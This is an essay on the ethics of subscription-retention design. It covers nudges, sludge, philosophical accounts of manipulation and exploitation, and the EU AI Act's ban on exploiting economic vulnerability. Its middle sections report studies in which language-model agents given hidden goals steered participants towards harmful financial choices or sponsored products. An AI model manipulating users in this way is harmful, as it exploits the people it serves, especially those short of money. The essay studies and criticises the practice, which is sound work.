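Suppose a firm asks customers to confirm a cancellation by phone, with an average wait of 15 minutes. An office worker can put the call on speaker and keep working. Someone with no phone credit may be unable to call, and a warehouse worker may have to leave his phone in a locker until the lines close. Another customer has the time and the credit but dreads being asked why she can't afford £6. The call is a nudge for the office worker but an obstacle for the others, so an average completion time is poor evidence that cancelling is easy.

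Making refusal easy may protect customers less than it appears to. Hansen and Jespersen argue that the freedom to choose otherwise is a weak defence of nudging in practice, because nudges work where people tend not to use that freedom. The drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania were all free to change their policies, and most kept the default.

Sunstein reasonably replies that people with little time and attention to spare, including many in poverty, benefit most from a good default. This supports enrolling them automatically in something useful. It is a weaker justification for steering customers at the cancellation screen, because they have already used some of their attention to decide, and asking them to decide again uses more.

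In the money-app example, the three screens affected distressed customers much more than others. Those customers may have valued the reminders more, or they may have found the screens harder to get through. A firm that says refusal is easy should know which explanation is right. It could ask a sample of customers who stayed whether they had meant to, and compare the two groups' answers.

### Could the firm defend it in public?

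In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein adopt the *publicity principle* from the philosopher John Rawls. It bars a government from choosing a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. The test also works fairly well for firms. An insurer could easily announce that it writes to every customer whose cover is about to end, but the money app would find it harder to announce that it shows two extra screens to people with less than £50 in the bank because those customers are more likely to give up.

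The principle rules out practices that depend on concealment, but a firm may sincerely defend a policy that hurts people. Hansen and Jespersen consider the principle inadequate even for governments. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017) argues that governments can nudge citizens without imposing an alien will on them if the nudging is suitably transparent and under democratic control. Companies can nudge without meeting either condition, and customers have less power than voters to act on what they learn.

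Bovens distinguishes *type* transparency, where a government, say, announces that it will use a certain psychological technique, from *token* transparency, where people can recognise each use of it. Announcing a programme of subliminal images would provide only type transparency, since viewers would still be unable to notice an image when it appeared. In a cafeteria, anyone can see that the fruit comes first. Bovens does not require a sign explaining why, only that a watchful person could work out the intention and object if she disagreed with it.

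He does not require a sign, partly because he thinks these techniques "work best in the dark". But Sunstein and Mills both cite later experiments in which nudges still worked after people learned about them, so a firm can't assume that explaining a helpful reminder would stop it from working. If an explanation would stop it from working, customers probably have a reason to object. Openness is not enough, however, because a customer may understand that a phone queue is there to wear her down and still be unable to wait. Conversely, De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can resist some nudges that are not transparent.

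### When the nudge updates itself

Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria has one fixed arrangement of food for everybody. Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, describes steering that adapts to each person. In her example, a driver can ignore either a speed hump or Google Maps, but only Google Maps responds, by calculating a new route and giving another instruction. A *hypernudge* keeps changing in response to what the person does and to trends among everyone else, and it sends data back to its owner for other uses. A single hypernudge can reach millions of people at once.

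Yeung doubts that notice and consent can make this legitimate. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, and she cites an estimate that reading them all would take a person 244 hours a year. She also argues that agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived with it. A customer who lets a money app read her transactions so it can warn her about her balance has not agreed to let it work out when she is least likely to finish cancelling.

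Mills defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback, and he points out that it is hard to refuse. A speed hump no longer affects a driver who has passed it, but a hypernudge keeps acting on people who refuse it until they give in or abandon the service. With most services, customers can escape the nudges by leaving. A retention system tries hardest to influence customers when they are about to leave, so it works against their last means of refusing all the other nudges.

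Prompts to stay that are easy to refuse one at a time can be hard to refuse in sequence. Suppose each prompt has a probability *r* of wearing down a customer who wants to leave. If the prompts act independently, her chance of getting past *n* of them is (1 − *r*)^*n*. With *r* at 5%, she has a 95% chance of getting past one prompt but only about a 60% chance of getting past ten. A firm that tested each prompt separately could truthfully report that 95% of customers refused it, yet miss the combined effect.

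Personalised steering also undermines Bovens's safeguard. A watchful person in the cafeteria can see the whole counter, but a watchful customer of the money app sees only her own three screens. She cannot tell that other customers get one button, or that she gets the screens because her balance is low. Although she can see each screen, the targeting is as hidden from her as a subliminal image.

Personalisation could, however, be a benefit. A single message suits some people and harms others, which Mills, following Sunstein, calls the problem of heterogeneity. In his example, US students applying for college financial aid received different text messages depending on whether they had started, half finished or completed the form. The money app could likewise send the woman who benefits from its warnings evidence of the charges she has avoided, and tell the man that he no longer uses the app.

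The nudge defence can still apply to a personalised system, but only under stricter conditions than a static design needs. The system would have to learn from some measure of the customer's welfare, not only from whether she stays, and it would have to stop when she refuses. Someone outside the retention team would also have to be able to see which customers got which version, since the customers can't see this themselves.

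### Three messages that may help

There is a strong case that some messages meet these conditions. Suppose an insurer writes to a customer whose payment has failed: "Your home insurance ends on Friday. If you have bought cover elsewhere, you don't need to do anything." Sunstein counts a reminder that a bill is due as an educative nudge, which works by informing people. The insurer's message corrects a mistake the customer could easily make, and she can ignore it without penalty.

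People's decisions about cover also do not seem to follow their risk closely. Sunstein and Thaler report that people living on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, and that earthquake cover rises after an earthquake and then declines as memories fade. These findings concern who buys cover. Going without it is harmful because the household has to pay for its own losses.

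That harm is easy to miss in data on people who leave. Suppose 10,000 households let policies costing £200 a year lapse, and one in 200 then suffers £25,000 of damage. A survey a year later would find that 99.5% of them were £200 better off, while the other 50 households faced a bill they may never be able to pay. Comparing them with households that renewed would not reliably measure the harm either. Households that let cover lapse may already have been shorter of money, which would make lapsing look more harmful than it is, or they may live in safer places, which would make it look less harmful.

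Suppose a borrower is about to abandon a debt-repayment plan. A useful prompt would remind her what she risks by leaving and tell her that she can ask for lower payments before she decides. People about to give up may not know that they can ask. A prompt that only urged her to keep going would be much less helpful, because a plan that takes her food money is bad for her.

Selection bias is a serious problem here too. For example, a fall in income might raise a borrower's chance of new arrears from 20% to 70%, while leaving the plan has no effect. If 70% of those who leave have lost income, but only 20% of those who stay have, then 55% of leavers and 30% of stayers will fall into new arrears. A lender could publish that 25-percentage-point gap as proof that leaving is dangerous, even though it comes entirely from the difference in lost income. A fairer test would send the prompt to a random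 half of the borrowers who miss a payment and compare everyone in the two halves, including those who left anyway.

The third case is a client who has missed two therapy sessions. The service could ask her whether she wants to rebook, take a break or stop, and tell her where to get urgent help. Sunstein uses a reminder of a doctor's appointment as an example of a nudge that isn't manipulative, and sending one message like this doesn't seem manipulative either. It is harder to know whether she should come back, since she may have recovered or be getting worse.

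Average scores for people who leave can hide the difference between those who are doing well and those who are doing badly. Suppose that, on a scale where higher scores mean worse symptoms, half of those who leave score 4 and the other half score 16. If those who leave and those who continue both average 10, stopping appears harmless, even though half of those who left are doing badly. Actual outcomes could be worse still if people who are struggling do not return the questionnaire. A randomized trial would help, but withholding all contact from people who may be at risk is hard to justify, so a provider would do better to compare two kinds of follow-up.

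All three messages differ from a retention pitch because some departures count as good results, whereas a retention team records every departure as a loss.

| Message | A departure that is a good result | How it could become a pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Home insurance is about to lapse | The customer has cover with another insurer | It uses fear of a flood to discourage switching |
| A debt plan is about to fail | The borrower has found a solution she can better afford | It leaves out lower payments or other ways to deal with the debt |
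| A client has missed therapy | She has recovered or found other help | It keeps asking after she has said that she wants to stop |

The money app could apply the same standard to its cancellation screen. It might honestly tell the woman, "You paid us £18 in the last three months. In that time you acted on two warnings and avoided £24 in charges." It would tell the man that he paid £18 and never opened the app. Both would see a working cancel button beside the message. The woman would have a good reason to stay, but the man would have little reason to, and the firm would lose £72 a year that it might have kept with its present screen.

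## What makes an attempt to keep someone manipulative

A cancellation screen can treat customers badly even if they can dismiss it with one tap. Suppose the money app tells everyone who tries to cancel, "Last chance to keep your £6 price", although the price will be £6 next month too. Most people would call this message manipulative, but philosophers disagree about why, and their answers lead to different verdicts on messages that are less obviously wrong.

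*Rational persuasion* changes someone's mind with facts and arguments that she can check. *Coercion* leaves her only one acceptable option, as when a lender threatens to demand full repayment of a loan if she closes her current account. She gives in because she understands her position. *Deception* means deliberately causing a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as one kind of manipulation and points out that people can also manipulate with the truth. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes. An insurer could similarly describe last month's floods to a customer who lives on a hill.

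### Four accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. On this account, being hidden distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are open. Deception fits the definition because a lie works only while the victim doesn't recognise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports a similar usage among experts, who often reserve the word for influence without the person's full awareness or understanding.

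It is less clear what has to be hidden for an attempt to be manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. Almost all customers know that a firm would like them to stay, so very little on a cancellation screen is hidden if only the intended outcome counts. If the mechanism counts, nearly everything that an uplift model selects is hidden, because customers don't know why they are seeing it.

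Guilt trips are a more serious problem for the account. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives them as a classic example of manipulation that doesn't depend on concealment. A person can recognize a guilt trip from her mother, or from a companion app that pleads when she says goodbye, and still give in. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who is aware of an influence is persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. But a customer who stays because a chatbot made her feel guilty was free to leave, so she wasn't coerced by their own description of coercion, and it would be odd to say that she was rationally persuaded.

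Sunstein's account handles guilt better. He calls an influence manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. Rational persuasion engages that capacity. A coercive threat may engage it too, since the victim can weigh the threat carefully before giving in, and a lie gives people false information to reflect on. But it is unclear how much engagement is sufficient. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which may tell smokers nothing new and yet don't seem clearly manipulative. A photograph of a flooded kitchen in a lapse notice is a similar case. One sensible reading is that more reflection is needed when more is at stake, so a quick prompt might be acceptable for a £6 app but not for a life policy that the customer could never replace at the same price. By the same reasoning, the £6 app requires more reflection when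 the customer has only £11 left.

According to the philosopher Robert Noggle, influence is manipulative when it aims to give someone a false belief, a desire out of proportion to the thing desired, or an emotion that doesn't fit the facts. Deception is manipulation of beliefs. Persuasion isn't manipulative, because it aims to make someone's attitudes fit her situation better. Neither is a coercive threat, because the fear it produces is justified. A guilt trip is manipulative if the person has nothing to feel guilty about. This account is easy to apply to beliefs, since a price either is or isn't about to rise. It is harder to apply to emotions and desires, because that requires judging how much a householder should fear a flood or how much anyone should want a budgeting app.

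Klenk proposes that the mark of manipulation is indifference. Manipulators choose whatever works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons to do what the manipulator wants. They need not hide anything or wish to mislead. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that checks a user's recent purchases and says, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." If the assistant produces that sentence only because shame changes behaviour, it is manipulative on this account, even if the meal was a poor choice. A persuader wants the other person to see the reasons. A liar who makes up a reason doesn't care about the real ones, while a coercer makes sure that the victim sees the reason the coercer has created.

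The indifference account may count too much influence as manipulative. Klenk borrows an example from Noggle, dressing up for a job interview, to show that some influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, yet isn't manipulative. A candidate who wears a suit simply because suits work could be as indifferent to reasons as the health assistant. A defender could reply that the suit shows the employer that the candidate takes the job seriously.

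### Five ways to keep a customer

The table applies each definition to five things the money app might do. The verdicts are not the philosophers' own.

| What the app does | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States truthfully what the customer will lose | No | No | No, unless it makes the loss look bigger than it is | Only if the firm chose the statement purely because it works |
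| Shows a discount only after she clicks cancel | Partly: she may not know that the firm held it back | No, if she has time to consider it | No: she now knows the real price | Probably not: a lower price is a reason to stay |
| Sends a message in the hour after her wages arrive | Yes, if she can't tell why it came then | Depends on whether the timing rushes her | Only if £6 seems smaller than it will feel later in the month | Yes, if the firm chose the hour because people give in then |
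| Announces a false "last chance" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a chatbot that keeps changing the subject | Not once she notices | Yes | Unclear: she may be tired, not mistaken | Yes |

The false "last chance" is the only case on which all four accounts agree without conditions. A rule against lying is enough to prohibit it without a theory of manipulation.

The discount looks fairly harmless to the customer who receives it. Customers who never click cancel have a better complaint. They go on paying £6, believing it is the lowest price available, and the firm profits from their not knowing about the discount.

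The four definitions require different evidence about the payday message. Someone applying the first would ask customers whether they understood the timing, while someone applying the fourth would check the firm's records for why it chose that hour. The same message at the same time could be innocent if the firm chose the time because the annual fee was due. The chatbot is arguably a conversational form of sludge. "Obstruction" describes the customer's complaint better than any of the four definitions does, and the complaint is just as strong when put that way.

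Even a true statement can be manipulative. Suppose the firm tests forty accurate sentences about its app and keeps the one after which the most customers stay: "If you cancel, you will lose your low-balance warnings." This gives someone who acts on those warnings a good reason to hesitate, but a man who hasn't opened the app since he changed jobs would lose nothing he uses. The sentence is true for him too, but the firm never asked whether it gave him a reason to stay.

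Klenk's account suits retention systems best because it concerns how a message is selected, which a firm's test records can show. But it works better as a warning sign than as grounds for a ban, since a great deal of ordinary advertising would also count as manipulative under it.

### Manipulation without intent

The bandit algorithm that chose the money app's three-screen exit did not model anyone's state of mind. On one common reading of the hidden-influence account, a manipulator must act intentionally, so the software could not manipulate anyone by itself. Klenk's criterion does cover the software, because a system that learns only from who stays is indifferent to customers' reasons by construction.

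Carroll and colleagues break the problem into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on a definition, because each part raises difficulties.

A system has an *incentive* to change people if doing so raises its reward in training. Engineers can look for one by drawing a causal diagram that traces how the system's actions lead to the reward. In the money app, the screen affects the customer's state of mind, which affects whether she stays, which determines the reward. The system is rewarded whether she stays because she is exhausted or because she understands her situation better. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since a badly trained system may never learn it. Longer horizons give a system more chances to change a person, because it can act on them over many steps.

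A system has *intent*, in their sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They stress that this is not a claim about machine minds. One definition they review has four conditions: the system had an alternative, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. The money app's bandit could have shown a different screen. It records who stays, estimates that more people stay after the three-screen exit, and is rewarded when they do. If an estimate counts as foresight, the bandit intends to keep customers. It doesn't intend to confuse them, because it has no record of confusion. A language model that plans to exploit a customer's fear of bank charges comes much closer to intending to manipulate.

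*Covertness* is hard to measure, because people can be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes. Measuring *harm* requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. For a news feed, that comparison is contentious because people disagree about which political opinions a reader should have ended up with. It is easier for a retention system, because the firm can compare the three screens with the plain exit and measure the difference in pounds. In the money-app example, this gave a loss to distressed customers of £600. The firm would still have to decide what the service was worth to them.

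Some accounts of human manipulation don't require full intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only intend to achieve an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. That account fits the firm better than the bandit algorithm. The firm wanted more customers to stay, gave the algorithm that goal and didn't check how the algorithm reached it.

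Responsibility doesn't depend on whether software can have intentions. Carroll and colleagues say that describing a system as having intent does not excuse its designers. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intention to an AI system from its designers' aims, the product's purpose or the effects someone could have foreseen, much as negligence law does. On any of these tests, whoever chose "customers who stay" as the objective is responsible for its effects. Where a vendor charges for each cancellation it prevents, both the vendor and its client are responsible.

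A firm can foresee a chatbot's general tendencies, even though nobody can foresee every sentence it will produce. Williams and colleagues' model learned to identify the 2% of simulated users it could influence, so a firm that rewards retention has good reason to check for similar behavior. Carroll and colleagues note that most American law on deceptive trade practices doesn't require proof of intent, although courts still treat intent as important evidence.

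### Chatbots that steer financial choices

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people. Some made financial choices, and others dealt with emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. The financial group chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop, each from four unbranded options. One option suited the imaginary buyer's needs and budget. The others were a probable scam, an expensive product with needless features, and a product that looked cheap but had recurring fees that eventually broke the budget. Of these three, the last most resembles a subscription that someone can't afford.

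Participants rated the options, talked to one of three agents built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first agent was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering participants to a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of established psychological tactics. All three knew the participant's personality traits.

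With either manipulative agent, people shifted towards a harmful option in about 60% of the financial decisions. For the neutral agent, the paper gives 35.8% in its abstract and 28.3% in its results, so the gap is large on either figure. People switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases with the neutral agent and in about 5% with either manipulative agent. Giving an agent a list of tactics as well as a hidden goal made no significant difference to how often people shifted to a harmful option.

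Unemployed participants seemed more likely to make harmful financial shifts than those in full-time work, but the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is at most a hint about people in financial distress. Participants did not spend their own money. The researchers also screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, which was a sensible precaution but excluded many of the people a retention system might harm most.

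*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, run at Google DeepMind using Gemini 3 Pro. Its finance task had 3,309 participants in the UK, the US and India. They divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the British version, between a steady fund and a riskier one. One group then talked to a model instructed to promote one of the funds using manipulative tactics. Another group's model had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive or invent information. A control group read cards whose arguments also favoured one fund. Afterwards, participants could keep a small bonus, £1 in Britain, or stake it on their chosen strategy.

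| Outcome | Model told to use manipulative tactics | Model told not to deceive | Slanted cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund, among those who had favoured the other | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Staked bonus money on their strategy | 62% | 60% | 52% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios. With the tactical model, 327 people switched and 175 didn't, so the odds of switching were about 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't, so the odds were about 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The ratio for the model told not to deceive was 3.05. For staking the bonus, the two models' ratios were 1.52 and 1.38.

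The difference between the two models was not statistically significant on either outcome. An instruction not to deceive therefore did little to weaken the steering, which should worry any firm that relies mainly on a line in its agent's prompt as a safeguard. But the instruction may have made the steering more honest. In the study's separate public-policy conversations, the only ones the researchers scored for tactics, 30.3% of the first model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour. This is only a correlation, and the automated judge that scored the replies was right on just 57% of a set of difficult examples. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that an auditor could measure a chatbot's influence by counting such appeals.

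These results show that the chatbot steered people, but not that it harmed them. Moving money to the steadier fund might be wise, and so might staking a bonus that could double or lose at most half its value. Because the control group read cards, some of the effect may come from simply having a conversation. A comparison with a chatbot that had no fund to promote would have separated the effect of conversation from the effect of promotion.

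A shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) made a closer comparison. It had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those who used a search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. The share was similar, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, but it rose to 61.2% when the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them.

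Warning people beforehand and labelling each promoted book "Sponsored" did not produce a statistically significant drop in the share who chose one, which was still 55.5%. This is a problem for the hidden-influence account as a guide to policy, since a firm could disclose its aim and keep most of the effect. A notice such as "Our assistant will try to keep you subscribed" might achieve just as little, although people may resist harder when they are trying to stop a payment than when they are picking a book. When told to conceal its intent, the chatbot persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but participants were worse at spotting which books it had promoted.

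Talking to a chatbot does not always change what people do with money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, some of whom acted as advisers. The others entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with one of the advisers and some with nobody. They knew whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the money was real. Neither kind of advice changed their decisions.

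These experiments show that a current model with a commercial goal can shift people's choices between products. None of them involved a customer trying to cancel, and none recruited people because they were short of money. No one has yet measured how much a model could shift a decision to leave, or what that would cost someone with £11 in the bank.

### What people notice in a chatbot

For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven conversational dark patterns. For each pattern, participants read two replies to the same request, one with the pattern and one without it. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive.

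Thirty-one of the 34 noticed when a chatbot pushed particular brands, and 31 noticed when one simulated sexual or emotional intimacy. Twenty-nine noticed when one posed as a licensed counsellor. Far fewer noticed subtler behaviour. Nineteen noticed needlessly long replies, 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 15 noticed that a chatbot was hiding where its material came from.

Participants overlooked patterns that resembled normal chatbot manners. They mistook praise for politeness and padding for thoroughness, particularly when they got the answer they wanted. Some trusted the model over their own judgement, and others recognised flattery but liked it anyway. Participants caught padding mainly when it wasted their time, so a customer trying to cancel might notice sooner than these figures suggest that a chatbot keeps changing the subject. She might be slower to suspect one that praises how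 well she has managed her money and says it would be a shame to stop now.

They also disagreed about who was to blame. Twenty-two blamed the company for the fake counsellor, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When a chatbot invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed the user for being taken in by flattery. A customer who thinks the software simply behaves that way, or that she should have known better, has little reason to complain to the firm.

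The participants were young, used chatbots regularly and in many cases studied computing. They also saw a non-manipulative reply alongside the manipulative one, and an interviewer asked them about manipulation. A customer alone with a retention agent has neither aid, so she would probably notice less. A firm that relies on complaint counts to detect manipulation will probably catch crude sales pitches but miss flattery.

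## When retention exploits financial distress

A firm can tell a customer the truth, give her time to think and still treat her unfairly. Suppose the money app offers a woman a £50 advance on her wages and states the terms plainly. She understands them and has a good reason to accept. If the offer is still unfair, it must be because of what the firm takes in return.

Exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). It differs from manipulation, which concerns how a firm changes a customer's mind rather than what it gains from her weak position. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A daughter who invents a flood warning so that her father will renew his home insurance manipulates him, but she doesn't exploit him because she gains nothing. A lender can also exploit a desperate borrower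 without manipulation, by openly charging him ten times the usual rate.

### A deal that helps the customer and still exploits her

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that exploitation can leave both sides better off. In the encyclopedia's example, a hiker lost in the desert meets someone who will sell her a bottle of water for $1,000. She rightly agrees, because the water saves her life. She is much better off than if the seller had walked past, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price. A firm therefore can't refute an accusation of exploitation just by showing that its customers agreed to the deal and benefited from it.

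The wage advance can work the same way. Suppose the woman will be charged £12 for late payment unless she pays a bill before payday. The app will lend her £50 for two weeks without interest, but only if she subscribes for £6 a month. She has no use for its other features. She pays £6 to avoid £12, so she gains £6. If a fair charge for the loan would be £2, she should have gained £10. Paying £6 to borrow £50 for 14 days is equivalent to a simple annual interest rate of about 313%.

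The subscription can also turn this gain into a loss. If she needs an advance only once in four months but keeps paying, she spends £24 to avoid one £12 charge and ends up £12 worse off than without the app. This is more likely if the app won't let her cancel while she owes an advance, as the FTC alleged of the cash-advance app Cleo AI in 2025.

One proposed test of a fair price is that the two sides share the gain from the deal equally. This is a poor test of exploitation because it lets a firm charge more as its customer becomes more desperate. If the loan costs the firm £1 to provide and saves the woman £12, the gain is £11 and an equal split gives a price of £6.50, so the £6 subscription would pass. But if her late-payment charge were £40, the "fair" price would rise to £20.50, although the loan would cost the firm no more to provide.

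John Locke thought a merchant could justly sell corn at a high price in a town close to famine, because that was the market price there. But he thought it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sold for £100, because the seller would be raising the price for one buyer on account of his particular need.

Locke's test poses a problem for retention systems because they often set prices customer by customer. A customer who relies on the app's advances every month has no alternative, so an uplift model classes her as a "sure thing" and she pays full price. A better-off customer who threatens to cancel gets the app for £3. Her price hasn't gone up, but she pays more than the other customer because she needs the service more. The test is less useful where every lender overcharges people in distress, since the market price then includes the overcharge.

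Wertheimer also separated whether exploitation is wrong from whether anyone else should intervene. If a regulator banned the advance, the woman would pay the £12 charge and be £6 worse off than with the advance. Banning the tie to the subscription would be better for her, provided the firm still found it worthwhile to lend. A firm that can't cover its costs on poor customers may stop serving them.

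### Are people short of money easier to steer?

People who want special protection for distressed customers often claim both that these customers are easier to steer and that being steered harms them more. The evidence for the two claims is very different.

The best-known support for the claim that financially distressed customers are easier to steer comes from research on scarcity, which proposes that money worries use up attention. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to think about how they would pay for a car repair, then gave them puzzles and a test of mental control. When the repair was cheap, richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well. When it cost $1,500, the poorer shoppers did worse. In the same paper, 464 sugarcane farmers in India scored lower before the harvest, when they were short of cash,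 than after it.

Wicherts and Scholten soon challenged the mall experiments, which had divided shoppers into rich and poor at the middle of the income range. When they used each shopper's actual income instead, they did not find the same pattern, and they suggested that money worries might distract anyone. Mani and colleagues replied that the pattern held when they combined their experiments.

Later studies conflict too. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) surveyed low-income Americans, a random half before payday and the rest after. Both groups did equally well on the cognitive tests. Those surveyed before payday were more eager to get money sooner, but were no more impatient about when to do a piece of work. In *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues paid some Indian pieceworkers part of their wages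 early. These workers' output rose by about 7%, and they made fewer careless mistakes. O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies from the wider scarcity literature and found that some results clearly held up and others clearly did not.

The payday study applies to the woman who cancels on the 27th with £11 left. Keeping £6 may matter more to her than it did on the 1st, but the study provides no evidence that she reasons less well. Being more impatient for money before payday could make her harder to retain, because the fee is due now and the benefit comes later. It would also make an immediate cash advance more tempting.

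None of these studies tested whether a cancellation screen is more likely to stop people in financial distress from cancelling than other people. In a 2024 review for the charity Citizens Advice, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, looked for evidence that online design harms vulnerable consumers more than other consumers. It found clear theoretical reasons to expect this but little research that measured it. For eight of the 20 design practices it examined, including hidden fees added during checkout, it found no studies comparing vulnerable consumers with others.

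The review cites a Citizens Advice survey, which found that 26% of consumers had signed up for a subscription by accident, compared with 46% of those receiving Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. But people on Universal Credit may come across more bad sign-up pages, or may be more likely to notice an unwanted £6 payment because they watch their balances closely. Either could explain some of the gap even if people on Universal Credit were no easier to mislead.

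Experiments can separate these explanations by showing everyone the same screens. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered Americans a dubious identity-protection service. About 11% accepted on a neutral screen, 26% after mild dark patterns and 42% after aggressive ones. The mild patterns worked significantly better on people with less education. A 2022 study for the European Commission by Lupiáñez-Villanueva and colleagues found a smaller gap. Vulnerable consumers facing dark patterns chose against their own preferences 51% of the time, compared with 47% for average consumers.

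Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Vulnerability*, found that dark patterns worked on every group they studied. They found only weak evidence that income, education or age made much difference, and they argue against rules that protect only vulnerable consumers.

Although these results differ on how much more dark patterns affect some groups, they all suggest that the patterns work on most kinds of people. Education and income are crude proxies for financial distress. Some well-paid people have little to fall back on, and experiments that sort people by income would misclassify them as financially secure. A better experiment would recruit people who had recently missed bill payments and people who had not, and ask both groups to cancel a real subscription.

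### The same £6 costs some people more

The claim that steering harms distressed people more relies much less on psychology. Suppose one customer has £600 left for the month after paying her bills, and another has £60. Economists often assume that the value of an extra pound is roughly inversely proportional to how much a person already has. On that assumption, an unwanted £6 fee hurts the second customer about ten times as much as the first. It can also lead to further costs, such as a bounced payment or a late-payment charge, which the first customer would be unlikely to face.

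The greater harm to distressed customers can justify stricter limits even if they are no easier to steer. The expected harm from a screen is the chance that it works multiplied by the harm when it does. If the screen were half as likely to work on the customer with £60 as on the other customer, it would still do her about five times as much expected harm. The two risks would be equal only if the screen were about a tenth as likely to work on her, and no experiment described here suggests a difference close to that size.

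This argument applies only to steering that costs the customer money, but steering can also save her money. If a reminder would keep her from losing home insurance she could never replace, the fact that she has little in savings is a reason to send it. A rule requiring firms to leave distressed customers alone would deprive those customers of help with the decisions where a mistake would cost them most.

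How a rule identifies the people it protects also matters. A ban on false deadlines can cover everyone, because no customer benefits from a false deadline. Stricter limits for financially distressed customers are most useful for practices that are tolerable when the stakes are low, such as a second appeal to stay or a discount that expires tonight.

### The European ban on exploiting economic vulnerability

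Under European consumer law, courts traditionally judge a practice by its effect on an "average" consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. Terryn and Martos Marquez, in *AI and Consumer Protection*, explain that courts can instead consider the average member of a vulnerable group if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on that group. The directive on unfair commercial practices lists infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability, but not poverty. The Commission considers this list incomplete and holds that vulnerability changes with a person's situation. Terryn and Martos Marquez go further and argue that most if not all consumers are potentially vulnerable in digital markets because firms control the design and hold the data.

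Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, explicitly prohibits certain AI systems that exploit economic vulnerability. A breach has four elements besides the use of an AI system.

1. **A vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation".** The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty as an example. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices say that temporary circumstances such as unemployment and over-indebtedness can count too. Loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely, although a separate ban on manipulative techniques may cover it.
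2. **Exploitation of that vulnerability.** The guidelines interpret this as making use of it in a harmful way. It is not enough that some of the people who use a system are poor.
3. **The objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.** Because an effect is enough, a firm can't defend itself by saying that nobody intended it. The influence must be substantial, so that it seriously impairs the person's ability to choose freely.
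4. **Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.** The harm can be financial and can build up over time. The guidelines also consider how severe and reversible it is and how vulnerable the affected people are.

The guidelines' clearest financial example is an algorithm that finds people in poor postcodes who are in desperate financial trouble and shows them advertisements for predatory financial products. Using data on a customer's finances is not prohibited in itself, and the guidelines accept systems in lawful banking services that consider people's economic situation to protect and support them.

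The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since 2 August 2025 the maximum fine has been €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcing, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them. There is hardly any case law on the clause yet. The guidelines are the fullest account so far of what it means, but they don't bind the courts.

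Suppose the money app also operates in Ireland, where the Act applies. The table lists three things the app might do, with an estimate of how the Act would apply to each.

| Element | Shows the three screens to everyone | Shows them only to people with low balances | Uses an agent to talk people with low balances into repeated advances |
|---|---|---|---|
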